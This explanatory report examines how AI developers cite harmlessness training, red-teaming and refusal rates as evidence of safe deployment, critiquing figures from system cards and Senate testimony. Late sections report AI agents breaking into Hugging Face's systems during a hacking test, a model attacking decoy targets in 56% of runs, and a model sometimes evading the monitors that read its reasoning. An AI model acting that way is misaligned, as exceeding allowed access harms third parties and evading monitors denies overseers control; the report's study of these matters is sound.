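# How AI developers have cited harmlessness training as evidence of responsible deployment

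## How models are trained to refuse, and what that lets a developer claim

AI developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests and cite that training as evidence that they release products responsibly. Critics say the developers are promising more than the training can achieve.

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast quantity of text to predict what comes next. Learning to predict text doesn't teach the model what to leave out, so the same ability that produces a cake recipe can produce instructions for a bomb. Developers therefore add a further stage, post-training, which shapes how the model answers users. The part meant to stop harmful answers is called harmlessness training, or safety fine-tuning. Developers also filter questions and answers, monitor use, and ban abusive accounts. The term "safeguards" covers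 all of these measures, including trained refusals.

OpenAI described one version of harmlessness training when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, mainly in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and the *GPT-4 System Card*. A system card is a developer's report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards, published with the model.

### How GPT-4 learned to refuse

The core method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. OpenAI took the method from InstructGPT, an earlier family of models that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI did not disclose the details of GPT-4's training data, so the InstructGPT numbers below are only a rough guide to its scale.

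The process starts with human trainers writing good answers to a range of prompts, and the model learns to imitate those answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage. It hired about 40 contractors after a screening test that checked, among other things, how well they spotted harmful text.

Next, a contractor ranks several of the model's answers to the same prompt from best to worst. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. This collects comparisons efficiently, because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

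Those pairs train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. Training adjusts it until the gap between two scores matches the odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, a rater would be equally likely to pick either. If the scores differ by 2, the rater would pick the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. The human judgements behind these scores are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and they wrote that the procedure fits a model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and OpenAI's researchers.

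Then, in reinforcement learning, the model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained version limits how much the model learns to exploit flaws in the reward model.

These four steps train a model towards whatever the raters reward, whether or not it is harmless, and the raters follow written instructions. When contractors ranked answers to train InstructGPT, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first, even if a request was potentially harmful. Truthfulness and harmlessness took priority only in the final evaluation. GPT-4 refuses certain classes of prompt because OpenAI told contractors to reward those refusals.

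Instructions to raters always leave gaps, and an early version of GPT-4 both gave some advice on committing crimes and lectured a user who had asked where to find cheap cigarettes. To correct such errors, OpenAI added a reward from a classifier, GPT-4 itself, which checks each answer against a written rubric. A simple rubric has four categories: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style (evasive or rambling), disallowed content, and a safe answer that is not a refusal. The model earns the extra reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering prompts that OpenAI knows to be safe. One rubric that OpenAI published had eighteen categories, enough to distinguish a bare apology from a refusal that gives reasons.

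Most of the prompts for this stage came from users' conversations, with their consent. OpenAI added others, including "boundary prompts", which a model produced by rewriting harmful requests into harmless ones that looked as similar as possible. These taught GPT-4 to tell the two kinds of request apart. OpenAI also had contractors try to get around the refusals, and trained on their rankings of the results.

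Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, published a later version of the technique in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. Two documents come first. A content policy defines which requests count as unsafe, and a behaviour policy assigns each kind a response: a hard refusal (a short apology and a statement that the model can't help), a soft refusal (for someone asking about methods of self-harm, an empathetic reply that still withholds them), or compliance. A grader model then answers a series of narrow yes-or-no questions about each response. Does it apologise? Does it judge the user? Does it comply with any part of the request? The total reward is

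R = R_rm + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where R_rm is the ordinary reward model's score, each φ is a feature such as the grader's probability that the answer to one question is yes, and each w is a weight. The quality of the grader matters a good deal. Against answers that the researchers had labelled by hand, the largest grader was right about 94% of the time and the smallest 44%.

Mu and colleagues wanted rules this detailed because raters fill gaps in instructions with their own habits. In one of their experiments, some raters favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is useless to someone in another country. The researchers did not study the two policies themselves, but assumed that the relevant people had already deliberated and settled them. The method can therefore make a model follow a company's policies closely, but it does not show whether those policies are right.

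Anthropic's alternative, introduced in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), keeps human ratings for helpfulness but uses a model to rate harm, guided by about ten written principles. The model first answers a harmful prompt, criticises its answer against one principle and rewrites it, and the developers fine-tune it on the rewrites. A model then compares pairs of answers against a principle, and its choices replace human harm rankings in training the reward model. Outsiders can read ten principles more easily than the tens of thousands of human preference labels that ordinary RLHF typically needs, though the researchers said they had picked the principles "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way".

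### Red-teaming

Developers also use red-teaming, in which staff, outside experts or other models try to make a system misbehave so that the developer can find its faults. A 2023 US executive order defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Many of the attempts are jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI has brought in outsiders for this work since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

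OpenAI began recruiting experts to red-team GPT-4 in August 2022 and engaged more than 50, in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. It acknowledged that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that this probably influenced what they looked for. One tester asked how to make a dangerous chemical at home with basic kitchen supplies, and an early version of the model gave the steps. OpenAI collected additional training data on such requests, and the version it released in March 2023 refused the same prompt. Developers use attacks that succeed in red-teaming as material for harmlessness training, and testers then attack the new version. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) call these rounds "break-fix cycles" in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*.

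Developers now automate much of the attacking. For its GPT-6 Astra model, released in September 2026, OpenAI used attacker models, including one it calls GPT-Red, to generate training material and test the result. Specialist firms do some of the rest under contract. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. Microsoft's team also uses automation heavily, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models could not reliably judge answers on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, so they used human specialists for those subjects.

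They also insist that red-teaming differs from benchmarking. A benchmark uses the same fixed prompts for every model, so the scores can be compared. Red-teamers look for failures that nobody has listed yet and report the faults they find. The number of experts or hours behind a red-teaming exercise is therefore a measure of effort, and it gives very little indication of how often the finished product fails.

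### What a refusal rate measures

The usual figure for how often a model fails is built on the refusal rate, the share of disallowed requests in a given test set that the model declines to fulfil:

refusal rate = disallowed requests declined ÷ disallowed requests in the test set

A model that declines 950 requests out of 1,000 has a refusal rate of 95% and a failure rate of 5%. The meaning of these rates depends almost entirely on which requests make up the 1,000. The developer usually decides what its policy disallows, chooses the test requests, and chooses the person or model that grades the answers.

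Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much the test setting can affect a reported safety score. Anthropic tested prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages and reported a "harmless response rate", which counts refusals as well as answers that redirect the user to something safe. The model scored 94.67% through the programming interface that software companies use, with no standing instructions, and 99.53% on Anthropic's consumer site, where standing instructions include safety guidance. The failure rate in the first setting was about eleven times that in the second. Both figures are accurate, but they would give readers quite different impressions of the model if reported separately.

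Scores also depend on how difficult the test is. The corresponding measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the "safe completion rate". OpenAI built the test around conversations that its existing models had handled poorly, and warned that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. An easy test set would make a model look better than its users will find it.

A model that refused everything would get a safety score of 100%, so developers also publish the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. For Claude Fable 5.1, that share was 0% through the API and 0.34% on the consumer site. The system prompt that raised the safety score also made the model refuse a few harmless requests.

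Readers also need to distinguish a rate from a relative reduction. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that its harmless response rate had risen from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4 to 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1, a gain of 1.5 percentage points. Failures fell from 2.73% to 1.24%, so the same result can accurately be described as a 55% cut in failures, which sounds far more impressive. OpenAI reported that refusals on its set of cybersecurity jailbreaks had risen from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for the later GPT-6 Astra. Failures fell by 79%, but 8.5% of the attempts still got through. GPT-6 Astra therefore had a larger relative cut than Claude Opus 4.1 but a higher remaining failure rate, though on a much harder test. OpenAI's best-known safety figure for GPT-4, an 82% drop in responses to disallowed requests, is a relative reduction, so readers can't tell from it alone how many such responses remained.

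### Four claims a developer can make

The same training and testing can support public statements of very different strength. The example sentences that follow are invented.

The most modest claim is that the developer took reasonable care before release, for example, "We spent six months testing this model with outside experts." Records of dates, contracts, the testers' findings and the changes the company made in response can settle most of it. Judging whether the care was reasonable also requires a standard, such as what other developers were doing at the time or what was already known about the risk. A company can meet that standard and still release a product with serious faults.

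A developer makes a claim of improvement when it says that a model does better on safety tests than an earlier or rival model, for example that it is half as likely to answer a dangerous question. To support the claim, the developer has to run both models on the same prompts with the same grader and settings, and it should report the rates as well as the reduction. Scores from two different system cards usually can't support the claim because, as OpenAI cautions, policies, graders and datasets change between them. The choice of prompts can also bias the comparison. OpenAI created some of Astra's jailbreak tests using attackers told to defeat its earlier models, and it noted that low scores for those models were therefore expected. To check that Astra had learned something general, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that had not been used to produce the training data.

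A developer making a claim of sufficiency goes further and says that a product is safe enough to release, for example, "Thanks to our safety training, this assistant is ready for every classroom." The developer then needs to say how much harm is acceptable and estimate how often the product will fail among its actual users, some of whom will try to break it, and how bad the failures will be. A refusal rate is one input to that assessment. A failure rate of half a percent may be tolerable for crude jokes but much too high for weapon designs. The developer also needs to consider other safeguards, since a filter may catch what the model lets through. Bullwinkel and colleagues hold that no single set of benchmarks can fully assess a system's safety, and that RLHF makes jailbreaks harder but not impossible. On that view, a high score can support a claim of sufficiency but isn't enough to establish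 it.

The claim that the same methods will keep more capable future models safe is the hardest to support. A good record over several generations helps, but a developer also needs a reason to expect that record to continue once models can do things that their testers cannot easily judge. Bai and colleagues thought that AI supervision might help to oversee very capable systems if the supervising model's abilities keep pace with those of the model it supervises, and if the supervisor stays true to its developers' goals. A good refusal rate today does not establish either condition.

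Developers' statements often combine two of these claims. "We tested this model exhaustively, so you can use it with confidence" claims both that the developer took care and that the care was sufficient. Evidence for the first claim may not support the second.

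## What developers said about safety when launching products

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. In the post that introduced it, OpenAI (2022) said the dialogue format made it possible for ChatGPT to answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes, challenge incorrect premises and reject "inappropriate requests". OpenAI also credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs", but gave no figure and named no test.

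OpenAI did not claim that its safeguards for ChatGPT were sufficient. It warned that the model "will sometimes respond to harmful instructions", and it expected the filter that ran alongside the model to miss some unsafe content and flag some harmless content. It asked users to report problems and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, learns from how people use it, and applies the lessons to the next one. It hoped to apply the lessons of ChatGPT to "the deployment of more capable systems". This is a weak claim about future systems because OpenAI committed only to keep learning.

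### GPT-4's three figures

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it wrote on the product page that it had spent "6 months making GPT-4 safer and more aligned" and had worked with over 50 experts. It also reported that "on our internal evaluations", GPT-4 was "82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content" and 40% more likely to give factual answers than GPT-3.5, the series of models behind the original ChatGPT.

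OpenAI repeated the 82% figure in the system card and added two others. GPT-4 handled sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm, in line with company policy 29% more often than GPT-3.5. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence fragments from the web, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

The 82% is a relative reduction:

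relative reduction = 1 − (new rate ÷ old rate)

An 82% fall could mean that GPT-4 answered 9% of the disallowed requests in the test where GPT-3.5 answered 50%, or 1.8% where GPT-3.5 answered 10%. OpenAI did not state either model's actual rate in the text of the system card, but it published a bar chart, with a scale from 0 to 50%, from which readers could roughly estimate both.

OpenAI described the test set as "challenging", meaning that the prompts were designed to draw out unsafe answers. The 82% reduction might not hold for everyday requests or for jailbreaks written later. OpenAI said on the product page that the evaluations were internal, but did not explain how it had selected the prompts.

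The 29% figure is harder to interpret because it could be a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. If GPT-3.5 followed the policy 50% of the time, for example, GPT-4 would have followed it 64.5% of the time under the first reading and 79% under the second. A relative gain would also mean that GPT-3.5 followed the policy at most about 78% of the time, since GPT-4's rate could not exceed 100%. "29% more often" normally means a relative gain, and elsewhere in the card OpenAI wrote "percentage points" when it meant them, as it did for GPT-4's lower rate of made-up facts.

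Of the three, the toxicity result is the easiest to use. OpenAI gave both rates, so readers can calculate that toxic completions fell by 89%, from about one in 15 to one in 137. The dataset is also public, so outsiders can run the same prompts. But the test measures whether a model produces abusive language when it continues a piece of text, not whether it will refuse to explain how to make a weapon.

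None of these comparisons isolates the effect of harmlessness training, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than its safety training. OpenAI would have had to run the same prompts on GPT-4 with and without the safety steps. The card does compare an early version of GPT-4 with the released version, but mainly through paired answers to individual prompts, which OpenAI said it had "cherry picked" to illustrate particular concerns. The figures are therefore decent evidence that customers got a better-behaved model than the previous one, but weaker evidence that harmlessness training was the reason.

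OpenAI was more cautious in its technical report. In the abstract, it credited post-training with better performance "on measures of factuality and adherence to desired behavior", a claim limited to what it had measured. In the system card, OpenAI came closest to claiming that its safeguards were sufficient when it presented the release as a balance between reducing risk, allowing good uses and learning from deployment. It also described those safeguards there as "brittle in some cases".

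The 82% figure spread quickly. Morrison Foerster's *GPT-4 Release*, a law firm briefing from March 2023, reported that OpenAI's safety work had reduced GPT-4's tendency to answer requests for prohibited content by 82% compared with GPT-3.5, and attributed the figure to OpenAI. The briefing gave no starting rate because OpenAI had not stated one in words.

### Claude 2 and Llama 2

Anthropic made a similar claim of improvement when it launched Claude 2 in July 2023. It said the model was twice as good as Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses on an internal set of harmful prompts, with responses scored automatically and periodically checked by hand. "Twice as good" is vaguer than "82% less likely". It could mean twice as many harmless responses, which would require Claude 1.3 to have answered harmlessly no more than half the time, or half as many harmful ones, which is possible from any starting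 rate. Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that no model is immune to jailbreaks.

A week later Meta released Llama 2 as an open-weight model, which anyone could download, run and retrain. Touvron, Martin and colleagues described the safety work in *Llama 2* (2023). More than 350 people took part in red-teaming, and human raters compared the chat version with rival models on about 2,000 adversarial prompts. From these comparisons and similar tests of helpfulness, the researchers concluded that Llama 2 might be a suitable substitute for closed models. They cautioned that the safety results depended on the prompts, the rating guidelines and the raters.

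Meta made claims of care and improvement much like its rivals', but it had far less control over how people used its models after release. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their models on their own servers, where they could filter answers, watch for abuse and close accounts. Meta could do none of this for a copy on someone else's computer. It also released versions of Llama 2 without chat and safety tuning, and further training can weaken the refusals of tuned models.

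Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that some users would have bad intentions, and said they had tuned the models to avoid subjects such as bioterrorism and cybercrime. Meta also told developers to do their own safety testing and tuning before building products on Llama 2, which left it to whoever deployed the model to say whether the safety measures were sufficient. That is reasonable for a company building a homework helper, which has every reason to keep the refusals in place, but it offers no protection against a person who downloads the model to remove them.

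### GPT-4o and the rule for release

By 2024 OpenAI had a written rule that tied a model's release to its test results. Its Preparedness Framework set out how the company would track catastrophic risks in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, the ability to act without human direction. OpenAI rated each category low, medium, high or critical, and a model's overall rating was the worst of the four. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) states, "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed."

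"Post-mitigation" means after safeguards. If a model scored high in any category, OpenAI would hold it back until safeguards had brought the score down to medium. In effect, OpenAI was claiming that any model scoring medium or lower was safe enough to release. Trained refusals could now count towards a formal release decision, whereas at GPT-4's launch OpenAI had cited them as part of a general account of its precautions.

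OpenAI's safety advisory group rated GPT-4o, before any safeguards, as borderline medium risk for persuasion and low for everything else, so it already qualified for release under the rule. As far as catastrophic risk was concerned, the case for releasing it rested on the model's limited abilities. Given ten attempts at each of 172 hacking puzzles, GPT-4o solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. In 100 trials, it never completed the tasks meant to show that a model could copy itself and keep itself running. For the biology tests, OpenAI also used a version that answered dangerous questions without refusing, since refusals would have hidden the extent of the model's knowledge.

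For more ordinary harms, OpenAI relied on post-training, and the evidence was better than GPT-4's because the card gives rates before and after further training for the same model. GPT-4o could process speech, and OpenAI trained it not to identify people by their voices. An early version refused correctly 83% of the time and the released version 98%, which cut failures by 88%. The released version also complied more often when it should, such as when asked to name the speaker of a famous quotation. That rate rose from 70% to 83%, whereas it would have fallen if the model had simply learned to refuse more often.

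The card also shows that claims of testing "before release" can be ambiguous. OpenAI brought in more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and worked from early March to late June 2024. But OpenAI released the text version of GPT-4o in May, and two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research, began their assessments only after that. OpenAI published the card in August. The outside work could inform the release of the voice features, but much of it came too late to influence the decision to release the text version.

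In the card, the text version scored 0.99 for safety on disallowed content. Scores this close to perfect were a poor guide to how models handled harder cases. In its card for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, OpenAI reported that the model avoided unsafe answers 99% of the time on the standard test but 85% on a challenging one.

### The change of 2025

Until the spring of 2025, the leading developers could say that every model they released lacked the most dangerous capabilities. Safeguards could be imperfect without risking catastrophe, because a jailbroken model still couldn't give a terrorist much help. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, described how this changed. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each conceded that its most powerful model might substantially help extremists make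 biological weapons, and argued instead that safeguards made the model safe.

Anthropic acted first, when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May. It had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for dangerous knowledge of weapons, but it could no longer rule this out the way it had for every earlier model. It therefore applied stricter protections that it had prepared in advance, including separate models, called classifiers, that check conversations and block dangerous answers.

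OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own computer. In the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, the company wrote that it would treat the launch as "High capability in the Biological and Chemical domain", "activating the associated safeguards". It gave similar reasoning in the card for GPT-5, which came out the next month. In a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

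OpenAI had also changed its rule for release. In the framework it applied to GPT-4o, safeguards lowered a model's risk score. In April 2025, OpenAI revised the framework to base the rating on capability alone, and allowed the release of a High model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The revised framework is more informative because the public can see the hazard and the protection separately, but it also relies more on safeguards. If GPT-4o's refusals failed, its low ratings for weapons and hacking still held. When a company has conceded that a model may be dangerous, a failure of the safeguards may expose people to that danger.

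The companies differed a good deal in the evidence they offered. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, OpenAI, and especially Anthropic, had published a reasonable plan and decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, though not a complete argument for safety. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think contained almost nothing about how its safeguards worked or how robust they were.

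xAI relied more on refusals. It reported that even without filters its model answered almost no harmful requests, 0% by default and 1% under a jailbreak. Yet according to the blog, the model did not refuse direct requests about making sarin, a nerve gas. The author allowed that xAI might have meant its safeguards to be narrow. Even so, the example is a serious problem for a claim of sufficiency that rests on a refusal rate, because sarin is an obvious thing to ask about and a rate near zero suggests that somebody has already asked.

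The author also doubted the companies' earlier claims that the previous generation of models, including OpenAI's o3-pro and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, lacked dangerous biological capabilities. The author thought the companies' published tests did not show this. If that is right, the safeguards had begun to matter somewhat earlier than the companies said.

OpenAI still reported relative reductions for other kinds of harm. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025), the company said it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, and had cut the responses that fell short of its standards "by 65-80%". OpenAI claimed both care and improvement in one sentence, as it had on the GPT-4 page two and a half years earlier. This time it also published baseline evaluations of the version it had updated, which gave readers more evidence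 than the percentage alone.

### The system cards of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI extended the same argument from biology to cybersecurity. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) described the company's first general-purpose model with protections for High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI treated its later GPT-5.6 models as High in both fields and wrote that it had fitted each model with safeguards "to sufficiently minimize the associated risks".

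Some weeks before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out Critical capability level" in cybersecurity for the model. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level, meaning that with the right tools the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In the same post, OpenAI said the model was fit for release because it believed Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to satisfy its Preparedness Framework.

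OpenAI claimed only to have done enough about severe harm, which leaves room for lesser harms. It stated this as a belief, based on a standard it wrote and applied to itself. It gave no estimate of how likely severe harm remained, so outsiders can examine the tests behind the judgement but can't tell how much risk the company found acceptable.

Refusals alone could hardly have supported the case for Astra, since 8.5% of the attempts in OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks still got past them. The company also added classifiers and after-the-fact detection, made the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts OpenAI considered risky, and restricted the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

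OpenAI also had to address harm that no user had asked for. Earlier in 2026, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, then built a simulation of the test with decoy targets that a model could attack instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Neither model had its usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the result is evidence about the models' own behaviour. However, a test modelled on a known incident may be weak evidence of how they would behave in a different situation.

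OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card gave about ten pages to harmful requests, jailbreaks and hidden instructions from third parties, and about fifty to whether the model stays within its limits and whether people can monitor its reasoning. Harmlessness training had been the centre of GPT-4's safety case, but it was now one part of a much larger one.

The launch announcements made stronger claims than the technical documents. A Filipino version of OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, introduced the model as the most intelligent and most aligned in the world ("aligned" means, roughly, that a model acts as its developers intend). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was a little more careful in a Fox Business television interview, which the network reported in *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. He called Astra the company's "most aligned model ever" and said it set "a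 new standard" for safety.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the launch, supports Altman's comparison better than it supports the one in the post. Astra does better than GPT-5.6 Sol in a series of results, including about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The overview doesn't compare Astra with other companies' models, so it can't support a claim about models worldwide. It also gives a more mixed picture than the interview, since OpenAI disclosed in it that Astra had become harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the systems that read its reasoning, it sometimes succeeded.

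In its post of 1 September, OpenAI wrote that monitoring "cannot replace good alignment of our models as capabilities increase", and that later models would need stronger evidence and safeguards that keep pace. It did not say that its existing methods would be enough for those models.

OpenAI next released GPT-6.2, on 17 November, after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* led with the quality and cost of professional work, and "Safety and alignment" was the sixth of its seven headings. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses what the models can do before it discusses safeguards, which is the order the 2025 argument requires. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement. The company said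 it had applied "our strongest safeguards yet".

Safeguards can be the "strongest yet" and still be too weak for more capable models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards in detail, made a related point about the alignment tests. He noted that the new models scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of them. Because he expected the tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow, he took similar scores to mean that OpenAI was losing ground. He credited the company with reporting plainly that the new models had at first resisted jailbreaks less well, a weakness that led it to adjust what they refuse.

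Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 similarly reports the model's harmless response rates and describes an outside firm's attacks on its cybersecurity safeguards. Google had already pointed to safeguards for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, but it published much less detail than either rival.

An outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how trained refusals and other safeguards work together. SecureBio, which studies biological threats, received early access on 26 October and described its findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI gave it several versions of the model with different safeguards switched on. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests in one biology test, on ways of evading screening, although comparable early versions of previous models had refused them. SecureBio reported the problem, and eleven days before the public release OpenAI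 supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test.

The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers would probably have hidden the gap from anyone who tested only the finished product. The episode supports OpenAI's claim that it was careful, since the company let outsiders examine the layers separately and fixed what they found. It also shows that harmlessness training can weaken from one model to the next, and that the developer may not be the first to notice.

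## What company leaders told the US Congress

Sam Altman testified before the US Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Witnesses at such hearings submit a written statement and often answer questions in writing afterwards. These documents are a better guide to what a company claimed than the spoken exchanges, because its staff had time to check the wording.

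### Altman's statement of May 2023

Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, said that before OpenAI releases a new version of its models, it tests the model extensively, asks outside experts for feedback, improves the model's behaviour "with techniques like reinforcement learning from human feedback", and sets up monitoring.

His example was GPT-4, which OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving before release. Outside red-teamers had looked for problems such as made-up facts, hateful content, disinformation and information about weapons. People had also given feedback on the model's answers, and OpenAI had taught the model "to try to refuse harmful requests".

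OpenAI's published account supports Altman's claim of care. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release. But Altman left out a finding in OpenAI's system card. The company had asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up competition between AI developers, and they predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this effect. The forecasters were not asked to weigh the benefits of an earlier release, and OpenAI called its forecasting method experimental, so the finding doesn't show that OpenAI should have waited. Still, it would have helped senators judge whether six months of testing was long enough.

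Altman wrote that when asked to produce content that OpenAI's usage policies disallow, "GPT‑4 refuses to do so more than 99% of the time." In the next sentence he acknowledged that OpenAI's models "still have limitations and can generate disallowed or inaccurate information in some cases", then added that the company had made significant progress.

The caveat was right next to the claim, but it gave senators little information beyond the number, since a reader would naturally take "some cases" to mean the remaining 1%. Altman's account of GPT-4's refusals did not mention jailbreaks, which people write and share precisely because they defeat those refusals.

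In the statement's section on privacy, Altman also said OpenAI teaches its models to reject requests for private individuals' personal information, which makes such disclosures less likely. The system card adds that someone could try to identify private individuals by combining GPT-4 with outside data.

In his statement's section on children's safety, Altman repeated that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. He conceded that OpenAI's systems "are not perfect". He did not include the qualifier "on our internal evaluations", which appears beside the figure on OpenAI's product page. The statement has about 50 references, but none for this figure. The figure comes from a general test of disallowed content, so it is only indirect evidence of how well GPT-4 protects children.

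### Where the 99% came from

Altman cited pages 22 to 24 of the 23 March 2023 version of the GPT-4 system card as the source of the 99% figure. The figure does not appear in the text of those pages, but they contain three results from which someone at OpenAI might have derived it.

The most likely source is a bar chart of the "incorrect behavior rate" for GPT-4 and two older models, with separate bars for disallowed requests. If GPT-4 behaved incorrectly on fewer than 1% of those requests, it presumably refused more than 99%. But OpenAI did not print the values, and the axis in its system card is marked only every ten percentage points. A 1% rate would produce a bar a tenth as tall as the gap between two marks, so readers could see that the rate was low but could not reliably tell 0.7% from 1.3%.

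The chart's caption describes a second measure, the share of answers that OpenAI's moderation software flagged. A model can have a low flag rate without refusing often, because the software can miss harmful answers and some harmless answers aren't refusals.

The third candidate is the toxicity test, in which GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time. The other 99.27% fits "more than 99%", but the test doesn't measure refusals. If this was the source, Altman gave the Senate the wrong measure. His reference covers all three results and doesn't show which one he meant.

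If the 99% did come from the bar chart, and the 82% reduction describes the same test, the two figures together also reveal something about the older model:

GPT-3.5's failure rate = GPT-4's failure rate ÷ (1 − 0.82)

Since GPT-4 failed on less than 1% of requests, GPT-3.5 must have failed on less than about 5.6% of the same requests and refused more than 94%. The improvement would therefore be less than five percentage points. The two figures are compatible, but they appeared in separate sections of the statement, and "82% less likely" suggests a much bigger change to readers who don't do the calculation.

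The phrase "of the time" also suggests ordinary use, whereas the chart describes OpenAI's set of challenging prompts.

Senators who looked up the cited card would have found its warnings more easily than the number. On page 22, OpenAI wrote that training against attempts to get around refusals "does not fully solve the problem of 'jailbreaks'". On page 21, it said it had designed and tested its safety measures mostly in English and had not robustly tested them in other languages. OpenAI later added an example in which GPT-4 sometimes let users generate images through Morse code requests that it refused in English. Shane Jones, a software engineer, had been the first to identify this fault publicly.

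The 99% figure does not appear in the source Altman cited, and a senator's staff could not have confirmed it from the published chart. The figure may well be accurate for OpenAI's test.

### Altman's written answers

On 22 June 2023, Altman answered senators' follow-up questions in *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023). He cited safety training to reassure a senator about children, explain how OpenAI decides what to release, and suggest how the law should assign blame.

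Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, described the rise in teenagers' use of social media and in reports of sadness and suicidal thoughts, then asked whether there was a way to deploy AI without making that crisis worse. Altman answered that OpenAI did not sell advertisements or try to maximise the time people spent with its products. He said the company barred children under 13, required parental consent for older ones, and trained its systems to refuse to generate several kinds of content, including "suicidal, self-harm or adult content".

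That sentence describes the training, not its results, so it would be true even if the model often failed to refuse. Altman gave no failure rate and did not repeat his May caveat that the systems were imperfect. Refusals also address only part of Durbin's concern. A chatbot could decline every forbidden request and still be bad for a lonely teenager who talks to it for hours each night. Altman responded to that worry by describing the company's business model, saying OpenAI wanted its services to be "useful, not addictive". The company has since faced lawsuits over self-harm.

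Another senator, John Kennedy, asked for a list of tests that a model must pass before deployment. Altman did not provide one, but said OpenAI "will sometimes set specific targets" for sufficiently safe performance, such as refusing a certain percentage of outputs in a particular risk category. At other times it made broader judgements, including whether its understanding of a model's risks had "converged" to a reasonably stable point. A safety board reviewed models likely to have significantly greater and more novel capabilities, while small changes to existing models went through only some of the tests.

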